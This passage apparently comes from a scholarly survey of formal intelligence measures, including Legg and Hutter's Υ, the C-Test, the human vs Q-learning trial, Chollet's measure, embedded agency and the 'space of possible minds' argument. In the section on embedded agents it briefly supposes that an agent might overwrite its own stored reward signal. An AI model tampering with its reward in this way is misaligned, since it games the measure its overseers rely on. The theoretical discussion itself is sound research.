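The answer here is g. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters go backwards through the alphabet, wrapping around from a to z, then y and x. The other letters go forwards two at a time, a, c, e and then g.

These numbers come from a variant of Levin's Kt, which counts running time as well as program length, on a very simple machine with three registers that each hold a letter. Designers of ordinary IQ tests judge by intuition how hard an item is and which continuation is right, but Hernández-Orallo could calculate both. He kept only series where no explanation nearly as good as the best one gave a different continuation, which deals with the problem raised by 2, 4, 6, 8, where a polynomial could justify any next number. In 2000 he reported that people's scores on the C-Test correlated with their scores on conventional intelligence tests.

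The C-Test leaves out most of the 2007 definition. The subject predicts a fixed series, can't affect it and earns no rewards along the way. The score adds up performance over a range of complexities instead of halving an item's weight with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Veness considered it an incomplete test of intelligence because a subject who can't influence anything never has to decide whether to explore.

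Simple programs can also do well on such items. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote one that got roughly human scores on several IQ tests. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes this as the first empirical demonstration that those tests are invalid for machines. The same objection applies to the C-Test, because a programmer could still write a routine that continues its letter series, even though they are graded by complexity.

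### A test that adjusts to its subject

A test for any subject must handle huge differences in speed and ability. A program may take thousands of actions in a second, while a person takes one every few seconds. Easy environments waste a capable subject's time, and a weak subject learns nothing in hard ones.

In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" test to solve both problems. It begins with very simple environments and sessions lasting a tiny fraction of a second. The next environment is more complex if the subject's average reward in a session is positive, and simpler if it is negative. Each session is also longer than the one before. A fast program can show its ability in the early sessions, while a slow subject scores almost nothing until the sessions are long enough for it to act. The examiner can stop at any time and use the current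 score as an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs.

For this to work, a positive reward must mean that the subject did better than chance. Hernández-Orallo therefore designed a class of environments in which random play has an expected reward of 0. He also required that no sequence of actions could lead to a situation where rewards stay good or bad whatever the subject does. These rules exclude the environments that Leike and Hutter call heaven and hell. A subject may still make a mistake it can't undo and end up permanently worse off, as long as its actions continue to affect its rewards.

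The anytime test keeps actions, observations and rewards, but it selects environments according to the subject instead of giving them fixed weights of 2^(−K). A learner that starts slowly and ends strongly, as Monte Carlo AIXI did in AIQ, may therefore spend most of a short test on environments that are too easy for it. The test also measures time in seconds instead of cycles, so a faster subject can score higher than a slower one that makes the same decisions. Under Υ, the two would score the same. Counting speed may be an improvement, since most people would consider quick thinking part of intelligence.

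### Twenty people and a learning program

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and their colleagues wanted tests that would apply equally to people, animals, machines, hybrids and groups. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes this as the aim of their whole project. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial of a simplified version, in which 20 people and a Q-learning program faced the same environments.

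Each environment was a set of coloured cells with random connections between them. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards of up to 1 in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative rewards as low as −1. The subject tried to collect the positive rewards and avoid the negative ones. Subjects could see every cell and both characters, but they had to work out which character was which. Good and Evil appeared on the screen as neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given people an unfair hint.

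Every test had seven exercises, each with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 moves, for 350 moves in total. At about four seconds per move, a person needed a little over 20 minutes. The average length of the repeating sequence equalled the number of cells, so a subject could usually see it repeat between six and nine times. The participants were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each person took a different test, and Q-learning was run on all 20 tests.

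| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The program's small lead was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), and the number of cells made no significant difference to either group. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a program lead of about 0.09. The experiment therefore rules out a large human advantage in these environments, but a small one remains possible.

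Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured an environment's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed and taking the length of the result. Rewards fell as complexity rose, both for people and for the Q-learning program. Complexity accounted for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7% in people's. The correlation was significant for Q-learning at every number of cells, but for people only with 3 and 6 cells. One possible reason is that people carried over what they had learned from one exercise to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

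Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not believe that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university researcher, so they concluded that something was wrong with the test. They considered these explanations:

- The researchers had tuned Q-learning for this kind of environment. They tried 400 combinations of settings in 1,000 sessions each and kept the best.
- The sample was small, and longer exercises might have given a different result. But people already found some of the hardest patterns very difficult, and Q-learning usually needs many interactions to learn well, so more time might have favoured the program.
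- Good and Evil repeated their moves regardless of what the subject did, which left no room for cooperation, competition or any other social ability.
- The method of generating environments made simple patterns very likely. Even the complex patterns offered no rich interaction, and nothing built on earlier knowledge.

They thought the last explanation was the most fundamental, and that a better test would give more weight to environments where subjects build up knowledge step by step and deal with others who react to them. Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

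The tuned settings support both explanations. Q-learning did best with a discount factor of 0.35, which gives an effective horizon of about one and a half cycles by Legg and Hutter's formula. The program matched people while giving little weight to rewards beyond its next move, so the exercises can't have required much planning.

The result is weak evidence against Υ itself, because the test used no environments generated by a universal machine and its longest exercise had 80 moves. But the researchers' diagnosis applies to Υ too. If people's main strengths are language, cooperation and accumulated knowledge, which matter only in environments with tiny weights, a person might score only slightly higher than a simple learner. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject the weights or find a reference machine on which such environments are simple.

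### Compression tests for language models

Most recent tests in this tradition are of large language models and use Kolmogorov complexity without Legg and Hutter's environments. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a model a data sequence and ask it to write the shortest program that outputs it. The data include audio, text, DNA and the output of randomly generated programs.

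The score is easy to check because the tester only has to run the program, confirm that it prints the right sequence and compare its length with that of the data. If a program of 200 bytes prints a sequence of 1,000 bytes, the compression rate is 0.2, and lower is better. A model that copies the data into its program achieves no compression. The supply of new sequences is practically endless, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Nobody can calculate the best possible score, because K is uncomputable, but for the synthetic sequences the testers know at least one program that works, the one that produced the sequence.

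Yoran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, leading models of 2024, performed poorly on both natural and synthetic data. Models they trained specially for the task compressed the synthetic sequences better than earlier methods did. A model can therefore score well by learning to compress one family of sequences, without becoming more capable in general. These results don't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

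Hector Zenil and colleagues proposed a related test in 2025 called SuperARC, which asks models to predict sequences and to find short descriptions that generate them. The group reported that language models did worse on binary sequences than its own method, which approximates algorithmic probability directly. The comparison is narrow because the sequences were very short and the method rests on the same theory as the test.

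Both tests drop actions, rewards and the weighted sum over environments. They test one skill that AIXI would need, finding short explanations for data, but not how an agent uses those explanations. A model could compress every sequence perfectly and still be useless in the slide game if it never tried climbing.

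## Other formal definitions and what they change

Test designers altered Legg and Hutter's formula to make it computable. Other researchers have altered it because they think it defines the wrong thing. They have changed the weights on environments, penalized agents for using computation or prior knowledge, replaced the average with a vote, and made the agent part of its environment. Each change can reverse the ranking of some pair of agents.

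### Which environments and goals count

People and practical AI systems combine some universality with specialisation to the environments and goals they usually deal with. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Someone chooses a probability distribution ν over environments and another, γ, over goals. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is then its expected performance on goals and environments drawn from them:

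the sum of ν(μ) × γ(g) × V(π, μ, g), over every environment μ and goal g

Here V(π, μ, g) is how well the agent π achieves the goal g in the environment μ. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) adds that performance is measured over the timescale natural to each goal. That might be one game for a chess player and one season for a farmer, so the definition doesn't need a common discount factor or a limit on total reward.

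Separating goals from environments adds no new tasks, since the environments in Υ already include goals, but it lets us weight goals and environments separately. A rescue team, for example, may know its goal exactly but know almost nothing about the terrain.

A narrow agent can score highest if the weights favor its specialty. Suppose a chess program scores 1 at chess and 0.1 at everything else, while a flexible learner scores 0.4 at chess and 0.8 at everything else. With a weight of 0.9 on chess and 0.1 on everything else, the chess program's total is 0.91 and the learner's is 0.44. Swapping the weights changes the totals to 0.19 for the chess program and 0.76 for the learner. Goertzel therefore proposed a separate measure of how general a system is, to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

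This gives up the single scale Legg and Hutter wanted, since a dog and a child would each need their own distributions. A developer could also choose ν after seeing what a product does best. Υ has a similar weakness, since Hibbard could make chess dominate it by changing the reference machine, but with ν the choice is at least explicit. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that Legg and Hutter's formula still works as a measure with a much smaller class of environments, and connects this to Goertzel's idea.

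### What the agent spends

Goertzel also defined an "efficient" version, which divides an agent's performance on each goal by the computation it used. Suppose a planner scores 0.9 using 10 units of computation and a simple learner scores 0.5 using 1 unit. The planner performs better, but its efficiency is 0.09, compared with 0.5 for the learner.

However, dividing by the computation used can rank a trivial agent above one that learns. An agent that always takes the same action might earn 0.05 using a hundredth of a unit of computation, which gives it a score of 5, ten times the learner's. To prevent this, the measure would have to count every agent as using at least some minimum amount of computation, or require a minimum level of performance.

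Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* objects that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, add that AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, would compute forever and never take an action.

Legg and Hutter had already answered this kind of objection in 2007, arguing that resource limits in a definition are either superfluous or wrong. If limited computation is unavoidable, every agent is subject to it and the definition needn't mention it. If it isn't, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent. They make a similar point with a rat that has human abilities, which would be more intelligent than a human on the efficient measure.

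The rat example is a good argument against dividing by the amount of computation used. But Legg and Hutter also say that a key goal of AI is to find the algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation, which is close to what the efficient measure calculates. Much of this disagreement is about which quantity should be called intelligence.

The claim that resource limits are superfluous is harder to defend. Υ doesn't include the real world's time limits, because its environments don't change until the agent acts, however long that takes. A driver who took an hour to decide whether to brake would crash on a real road, but could still get a perfect score in Legg and Hutter's model.

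A time limit fixes this without dividing by anything. Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", from 1995, compares programs that run on the same machine. As Orseau and Ring describe it, the program computes for a fixed period in each cycle, such as a hundredth of a second. If it has no action ready, the environment gets a default action and the program keeps computing in the next cycle. The best agent is the program with the highest average utility. Slow thinking therefore lowers an agent's score only where delay does harm, and a rat and a human who both decide in time and act alike get the same score.

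*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines generality as expected performance on tasks drawn from a chosen distribution under a stated budget of this kind. It argues that calling a system general isn't a stable claim unless the budget is named. Performance can rise slowly as the budget grows, hit a bottleneck or jump suddenly. The drawback is that an agent's score then depends on the budget, and the ranking of two agents may reverse as the budget grows.

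Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of a system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, 2007). He has in mind a system with finite processing power that must respond in real time and deal with problems nobody prepared it for. AIXI, which scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, falls outside this definition because it has unlimited computation. A complete look-up table is also excluded, because it already holds every answer.

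Legg and Hutter's example of a vastly more powerful computer is a weaker objection to Wang's definition than it seems, because such a computer would still run out of time on hard enough problems and so could still count as intelligent. The definition excludes only a machine with no relevant limits, and whether to call that machine intelligent is a question about how to use the word. A bigger problem is that the definition has no formula, so it can be used to identify intelligent systems but not to rank them.

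W. D. Smith's 2006 definition limits the problems instead of the agent. The agent answers a series of problems, gets a score for each answer, and may try again or move on. Its intelligence is its total score as a function of time, so one agent may be ahead of another after ten steps and behind after a thousand. Smith allows only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Legg and Hutter object that an agent that could also solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent. They also note that Smith doesn't specify which problems to use.

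### How the agent acquired its skill

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can "buy" skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. When a system reaches a required level of skill at a task, the task contributes roughly

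generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

to its score. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the shortest program for the training examples doesn't already supply. Prior knowledge is the share the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received in training. Chollet averages over possible courses of training and over tasks, with more weight on tasks that people value more.

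Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One started with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other started with 0.5 and needed 0.7, so it scores 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.5. The first therefore counts as four times as intelligent at this task. An agent that does nothing can't get a high score from a small denominator, because it never reaches the required skill.

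Chollet also limits the tasks to those within human experience, for reasons that Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. One is the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can therefore do better than chance only if it suits the problems it faces. Another is that psychologists validate intelligence tests by checking that scores predict things people value, such as success at school. He concludes that a "valid" measure makes sense only relative to human values.

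The theorem doesn't count against Υ, because it assumes that all problems have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter chose unequal weights. Hibbard's proof that every agent can get the same score makes the same assumption. Chollet himself says that equal weights don't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. The theorem shows that a measure needs some preference among tasks, but not that the preference has to be human. His point about validity is stronger if we want to predict how useful a system will be to people, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that also applied to agents with nothing human about them.

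Chollet's objection that a high score may reflect built-in knowledge or long experience applies partly to Υ. Υ penalises agents that need a lot of experience within an environment, because rewards count from the first cycle. Legg and Hutter say that a fast learner could be called "data efficient" in this sense. Knowledge of a single complex game also adds very little to the score, because one complex environment has a tiny weight. But a large enough look-up table, with all its answers built in, can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Chollet's measure would give the table much less credit than a system that started with little knowledge and learned the same skills.

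The two measures also differ on training. An agent that has studied a thousand environments before the test is a different policy from the untrained one, and its Υ may be much higher. Chollet would attribute the improvement to experience rather than intelligence. His view is closer to ordinary usage, because we don't usually say that a chess course makes someone more intelligent.

To apply Chollet's formula, however, a tester has to know what a system knew at the start and how much useful information its training contained, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal either. Both quantities are also defined using the lengths of shortest programs, so the formula, like Υ, is uncomputable. Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, ARC, along with the definition. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, so the design of the puzzles has to control for knowledge and experience.

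### How the scores are combined

An average can hide serious weaknesses. *The Relativity of AGI* includes a variant that scores an agent by the highest level of performance it reaches on at least a given share of tasks. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks. One agent scores 1 on six of them and 0 on the other four, while a second scores 0.5 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.5. But if the required share is 90%, the first agent's score under this variant is 0 and the second's is 0.5.

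Alexander compares agents in pairs instead of giving each a numerical score. He treats each environment as a voter that chooses the agent that earns more reward in it, or declares a tie if both earn the same.

Simple majority voting can go in circles. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order in one environment, in the order B, C, A in a second, and C, A, B in a third. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no ranking. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any ranking rule that meets a few reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters there is a way out, which uses a mathematical object called an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a list of winning blocs of environments that obeys these rules:

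- The empty bloc never wins.
- Adding environments to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any bloc, either it wins or the bloc of all other environments wins.

One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more reward form a winning bloc. These comparisons can't be circular, because the environments shared by two winning blocs also form a winning bloc. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, so A is more intelligent than C.

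No single environment may be a winning bloc, because it would then be a dictator. By the last rule, the set of all environments except any one must therefore be a winning bloc. Since the overlap of winning blocs is also a winning bloc, the same holds for the set of all environments except any million. An agent that does better than another in the million simplest environments but worse in all the others therefore ranks lower. No finite number of environments can influence the ranking, whereas under Υ a finite number determines nearly the whole score.

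The size of a win doesn't matter either. Alexander defends this by noting that every environment has copies with all rewards multiplied by 10,000 or by 0.00001, so the size of a reward is arbitrary. This argument is convincing when rewards have no common scale, but less so in Legg and Hutter's class of environments, where the total reward can never exceed 1.

A more serious objection is that nobody can construct an ultrafilter of the required kind, although mathematicians can prove that they exist. If A wins in all the even-numbered environments and B in all the odd-numbered ones, one of them has to be the winner, but which one depends on the ultrafilter. This is worse than the choice of a reference machine, which someone can at least specify.

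Alexander chose this approach because it is simple enough for proving theorems about how agents relate to each other. One theorem concerns a team that acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. Under his approach, the team always ties with A or with B, whereas under Υ it can beat both. Suppose two environments have a weight of 1/2 each, one starting with an even observation and the other with an odd one. If A earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and B does the reverse, each scores 1/2 and the team scores 1. The lottery mixture that Alexander and colleagues studied later would score 1/2, because its choice of member doesn't depend on the environment.

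Alexander replies that the conflict with Υ is smaller than it looks. A contrived reference machine could give environments with odd first observations almost no weight, and the team would then score about the same as A. This shows only that a bad choice of machine can hide the benefit of teamwork. He also accepts that his comparison treats intelligence as more monolithic than it is. He says the comparison isn't really suited to human beings, because his agents stay fixed from one environment to the next.

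Another of his results concerns agents that stop playing once they have earned enough. If no reward is negative, stopping can never make an agent more intelligent. If rewards can be negative, stopping may protect what the agent has already earned, and which agent is better depends on how much risk we want it to take. Υ ranks them by expected reward, which treats a certain gain of 0.5 as equal to an even chance of gaining 1 or nothing.

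### Where the agent sits

Nothing in Legg and Hutter's environments can damage an agent or change how it works. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. An agent that doesn't recognise it is part of the world may take serious risks with its own hardware.

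Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two stages. They first put the agent's program and memory inside the environment, which can rewrite both. In each cycle the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. A separate computer with unlimited power still runs the program. In the second stage, the environment runs the program instead, so it also determines how much computing time and memory the agent has.

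Actions and observations are no longer needed as separate items, because both are just changes in the state of the world. All that remains to be chosen is the program the agent starts with. Its value is

V = the expected sum of γₜ × u(history up to step t), over all steps t

where u is the utility of what has happened so far, between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1. The expectation uses ρ, an estimate of how the world behaves. The best agent is the most valuable starting program of at most a fixed number of bits. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring compare the limit to the amount of code that programmers are willing to write. Once the agent is running, it may grow beyond it.

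They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it earns 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may cross the grid and destroy the heart, so a good starting pattern might have to detect and avoid them.

Two programs that follow the same policy can now get different scores, because one may be slower or easier to destroy. AIXI can no longer be ranked, because no program can run it. No agent does at least as well as every other agent in all environments in the long run, because an environment that can read an agent's code can give that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1.

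The definition is less general than Υ because it uses one utility function instead of many goals. In a calm region of the Game of Life, a block of four living cells never changes. If that block were the heart, it would get the maximum score without doing anything. A designer could make the goal vary by having u read a reward signal stored in the agent's memory, but the agent might then overwrite the signal. Legg and Hutter avoided this problem by keeping rewards out of the agent's reach.

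Orseau and Ring say that we know far too little about ρ, which stands for our universe. They also concede that their framework may be a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI, because it makes an agent's individual actions harder to reason about.

A further objection concerns agents that reason about their own successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) describes Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's work on agents that rely on formal proofs. An agent with an important task may prove that a later version of itself will do it, and so put it off. If every later version reasons the same way, the task never gets done. A simple safeguard against this can stop the agent from approving even obviously safe changes to its own code. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids such problems by calculating each program's value from outside and picking the best, whether or not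 it reasons about itself. This is enough to rank agents, but anyone trying to build a high-ranking one would still face these problems.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, describes an ideal agent for worlds that contain several agents, instead of a score. Unlike AIXI, which predicts only its perceptions, this agent also predicts its own actions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, and simpler universes get more weight. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description covers both. The agent therefore tends to expect others to act as it does.

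This matters when an agent meets its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. In standard game theory, a rational player defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues' agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

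The same example shows how embedding could change a ranking. Υ keeps each environment fixed while it compares agents. Against a fixed partner that always cooperates, a defector earns 5 and a cooperator earns 3. But if each agent plays a copy of itself, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator still earns 3. Defenders of causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, would reply that an agent's choice doesn't affect its copy. They would say the cooperator does better because the match pairs it with another cooperator, not because its choice was more rational.

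AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any world that contains a second AIXI, because they cover only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device. Their agents can then predict one another consistently, but nobody can build the device. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines the most direct alternative, "joint AIXI", which treats actions and perceptions as a single sequence to predict. The analysis produced both positive and negative results, although researchers had usually assumed without proof that this approach would fail.

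### Whether the shortest hypothesis is the best

All the definitions that use Kolmogorov complexity favor short programs. Michael Timothy Bennett argues against this preference in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). Among the hypotheses that fit the examples seen so far, he recommends the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least.

He argues by counting. Suppose ten further decisions might be correct, and each of the 2¹⁰ possible sets of them is equally likely to be the right one. A hypothesis that allows eight of the decisions is compatible with 2⁸ sets, so it has a 1 in 4 chance of generalising. One that allows only five is compatible with 2⁵ sets and has a 1 in 32 chance. The length of a hypothesis doesn't affect its chance. In Bennett's experiments with small binary arithmetic problems, the weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and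 5 times as often as the shortest.

If all tasks are equally likely, a learner that prefers weak hypotheses, which rule out fewer possibilities, should beat one that prefers short hypotheses. Under Υ, AIXI, which prefers short programs, ranks first because the measure gives short programs the same extra weight. Bennett is right that brevity has no special value if all tasks are equally likely, but much of his argument depends on that assumption. If tasks with simple rules are more likely, a short hypothesis may still be the better choice even if it rules out more. Bennett's proposal also requires choosing a vocabulary instead of a reference machine, because splitting one possibility into several changes the count of possibilities.

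The table sets the definitions beside Υ.

| Definition | What is averaged | Weights | Cost counted? | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Υ) | reward in each environment | 2^(−K) | no | no |
| Pragmatic general intelligence | success at each goal in each environment | chosen distributions | no | depends on the distributions |
| Efficient pragmatic version | success divided by computation | chosen distributions | yes | depends on the distributions |
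| Wang's definition | nothing | none | yes, as a condition | gives no score |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | difficulty divided by knowledge and experience | value of each task to people | data, but not computation | no |
| Comparison by ultrafilter | nothing; environments vote | a list of winning blocs | no | no |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | utility over time | estimate of the world and time weights | yes, through the environment | not with a universal prior |
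| Bennett's weakness | success in generalising to each task | equal | no | yes, with a finite vocabulary |

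## Whether human-like minds are a small fraction of possible general intelligences

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence for agents that need not resemble people. Many writers on AI go further and claim that minds like ours are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so an artificial mind would probably be very different from us. The idea of such a range is older than Υ. Some of these writers refer to Legg and Hutter's work, but nobody has derived the claim from the formula.

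### Where the claim comes from

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman opened the discussion in 1984 with his paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, recounts that Sloman saw many discontinuities in this space, with no smooth gradation between minds and no single line dividing them from things without minds. Sloman wanted researchers to study what different systems can do and how their inner workings explain it. In later work he paired a space of designs with a space of niches, which are sets of requirements that a design may have to meet. He expected no single right architecture, because many designs can succeed, each with its own trade-offs.

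*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in that space minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Sloman proposed charting such a space, which can be done without knowing how large any part of it is.

The picture of humanity as a dot comes from *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. On his map of possible minds, the dot is tiny because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Larger and larger regions around it contain transhuman minds that we would still recognise as people, the posthuman minds they might grow into, and finally minds in general. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

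Yudkowsky used the map mainly to warn against generalising about AI. A trillion bits can specify 2^1,000,000,000,000 designs, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices. It still allows claims about what most minds are like.

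The warning is sensible, but a huge number of designs doesn't by itself make a general claim unlikely to be true. For example, Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do what AIXI does, and their proof covers every program of up to a trillion bits. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that human minds are close together, but the size of their dot on the map also depends on how far apart the other minds are, and the map has no scale.

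Yampolskiy treated minds as programs that show intelligence when run, and he accepted Legg's definition of intelligence as good enough for the purpose. He argued that there are infinitely many minds, because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is N, change the number to N + 1, and repeat this forever. Adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step, then two, and so on, gives another endless series. He concluded that human minds, with about 7 billion alive at the time and 100 billion in all of history, are a "small constant size subset" of all minds.

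This compares people who have actually lived with possible minds. A fair comparison would count possible human minds, and Yampolskiy's own method produces infinitely many of those. A simulated person who runs one, two or three nanoseconds slower per step is still a simulated person. When both sets are infinite, their sizes don't determine what fraction of possible minds are human. For example, half of all whole numbers are even if we count them in the usual order. If we instead take two odd numbers for every even one, we still reach every number eventually, but the share of even numbers is a third.

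In his 2014 survey of research on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel interprets Legg and Hutter's measure as placing humans far below the maximum. That may well be right, but it doesn't show what fraction of possible agents score as high as humans. If the highest possible score were 0.6, an agent that scored 0.2 would be far below it whether one agent in a billion or nearly every agent scored at least 0.2.

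### What Legg and Hutter say about people

Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, where the structure is easy to find and use. They are less sure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing particular kinds of sensory information. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, but that it is hard to know without experiments. In a later trial, 20 people and Q-learning earned similar rewards, but the environments were too simple to settle the matter.

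The passage is about how well people would score. Legg and Hutter do not estimate what proportion of agents resemble people, and their formula could not produce such an estimate because it weights environments, not agents.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Legg and Hutter preferred the term "universal intelligence" because human intelligence is "far too limited". In Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper, however, those words describe a way of judging machines, not the human mind. Legg and Hutter say it may be reasonable to count a machine as intelligent if it displays properties we associate with human intelligence, but that in other situations this view is too limited and anthropocentric.

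### The premises of the argument

Spelled out, the argument that human-like minds are rare needs four premises:

1. Some possible agents are generally intelligent.
2. Some of those agents are human-like.
3. There is a suitable way to weight agents, so that one group can be a definite fraction of another.
4. With those weights, the human-like agents have only a small part of the total weight of all generally intelligent agents.

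Υ helps with the first premise because, once someone chooses a reference machine and a minimum score, every agent above the minimum counts as generally intelligent. That set of agents may not match what other writers mean by minds. Yudkowsky suggests that AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking, arguably isn't a mind because it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror, despite its infinite power. AIXI may therefore lie outside his map of minds.

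The share in the fourth premise is

weight of human-like generally intelligent agents / weight of all generally intelligent agents

This fraction leaves out agents that can't do anything useful. Suppose only ten of a billion programs are generally intelligent, and six of those ten are human-like. Human-like minds are then 6 in a billion of all programs but 60% of the general intelligences. Most trillion-bit strings presumably do nothing intelligent, so we can't use Yudkowsky's enormous number to estimate what share of general intelligences are human-like.

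"Human-like" can refer to architecture, behaviour or goals, and an agent can be human-like in one of these senses but not another. Arbital bases the human dot on shared parts of the brain, such as the cerebral cortex, cerebellum and thalamus. Dogs have those parts too, so by that standard a dog may be more human-like than a program that converses exactly as a person would, even though the program is closer in behaviour. Yampolskiy proposes a behavioural test for a related idea, saying that two minds understand each other if they give similar outputs for the same inputs. Υ can't identify human-like architecture, because it depends only on what an agent does.

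The fraction also depends on how strictly we define "human-like". Yampolskiy quotes Ivan Havel's proposal to represent every possible intelligence as a point in a space with one axis for each ability. Suppose human-like minds span a tenth of every axis. They fill a hundredth of the space if there are two abilities, but only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it if there are a hundred. The fraction can therefore be tiny merely because the space has many dimensions, and any other group that spans a tenth of every axis is just as small. Stretching the axes would also change the volumes, and most abilities have no natural unit.

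### How to weight possible minds

The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show how much depends on the method of counting. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the same circle. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. The phrase "a random mind" is ambiguous in the same way, because there is more than one method of choosing a mind at random.

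The simplest method would be to give every program equal weight, but this is impossible because there are infinitely many programs, as there are environments.

A limit on length makes it possible to weight all strings equally, but equal weights favour short programs. The kind of reference machine Legg and Hutter use stops reading at the end of a program, so any bits after that have no effect. If all strings of a trillion bits have equal weight, one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ begins with any given program of 1,000 bits, while only one in 2²⁰⁰⁰ begins with a given program of 2,000 bits. The programs therefore get weights of 2^(−length).

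We could instead count policies equally, by limiting the number of cycles and listing every possible table of responses. Suppose an agent's score depends almost entirely on what it does in 20 situations and hardly at all on what it does in 1,000 others. If there are two actions, each way of handling the 20 well comes with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of handling the rest. Nearly all the agents with high scores then act without any pattern in the other 1,000 situations, and only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does what a particular person would do in all of them. By this count human-like agents are extremely rare, but so is every other recognisable kind of agent, including cat-like agents and agents that act as AIXI would.

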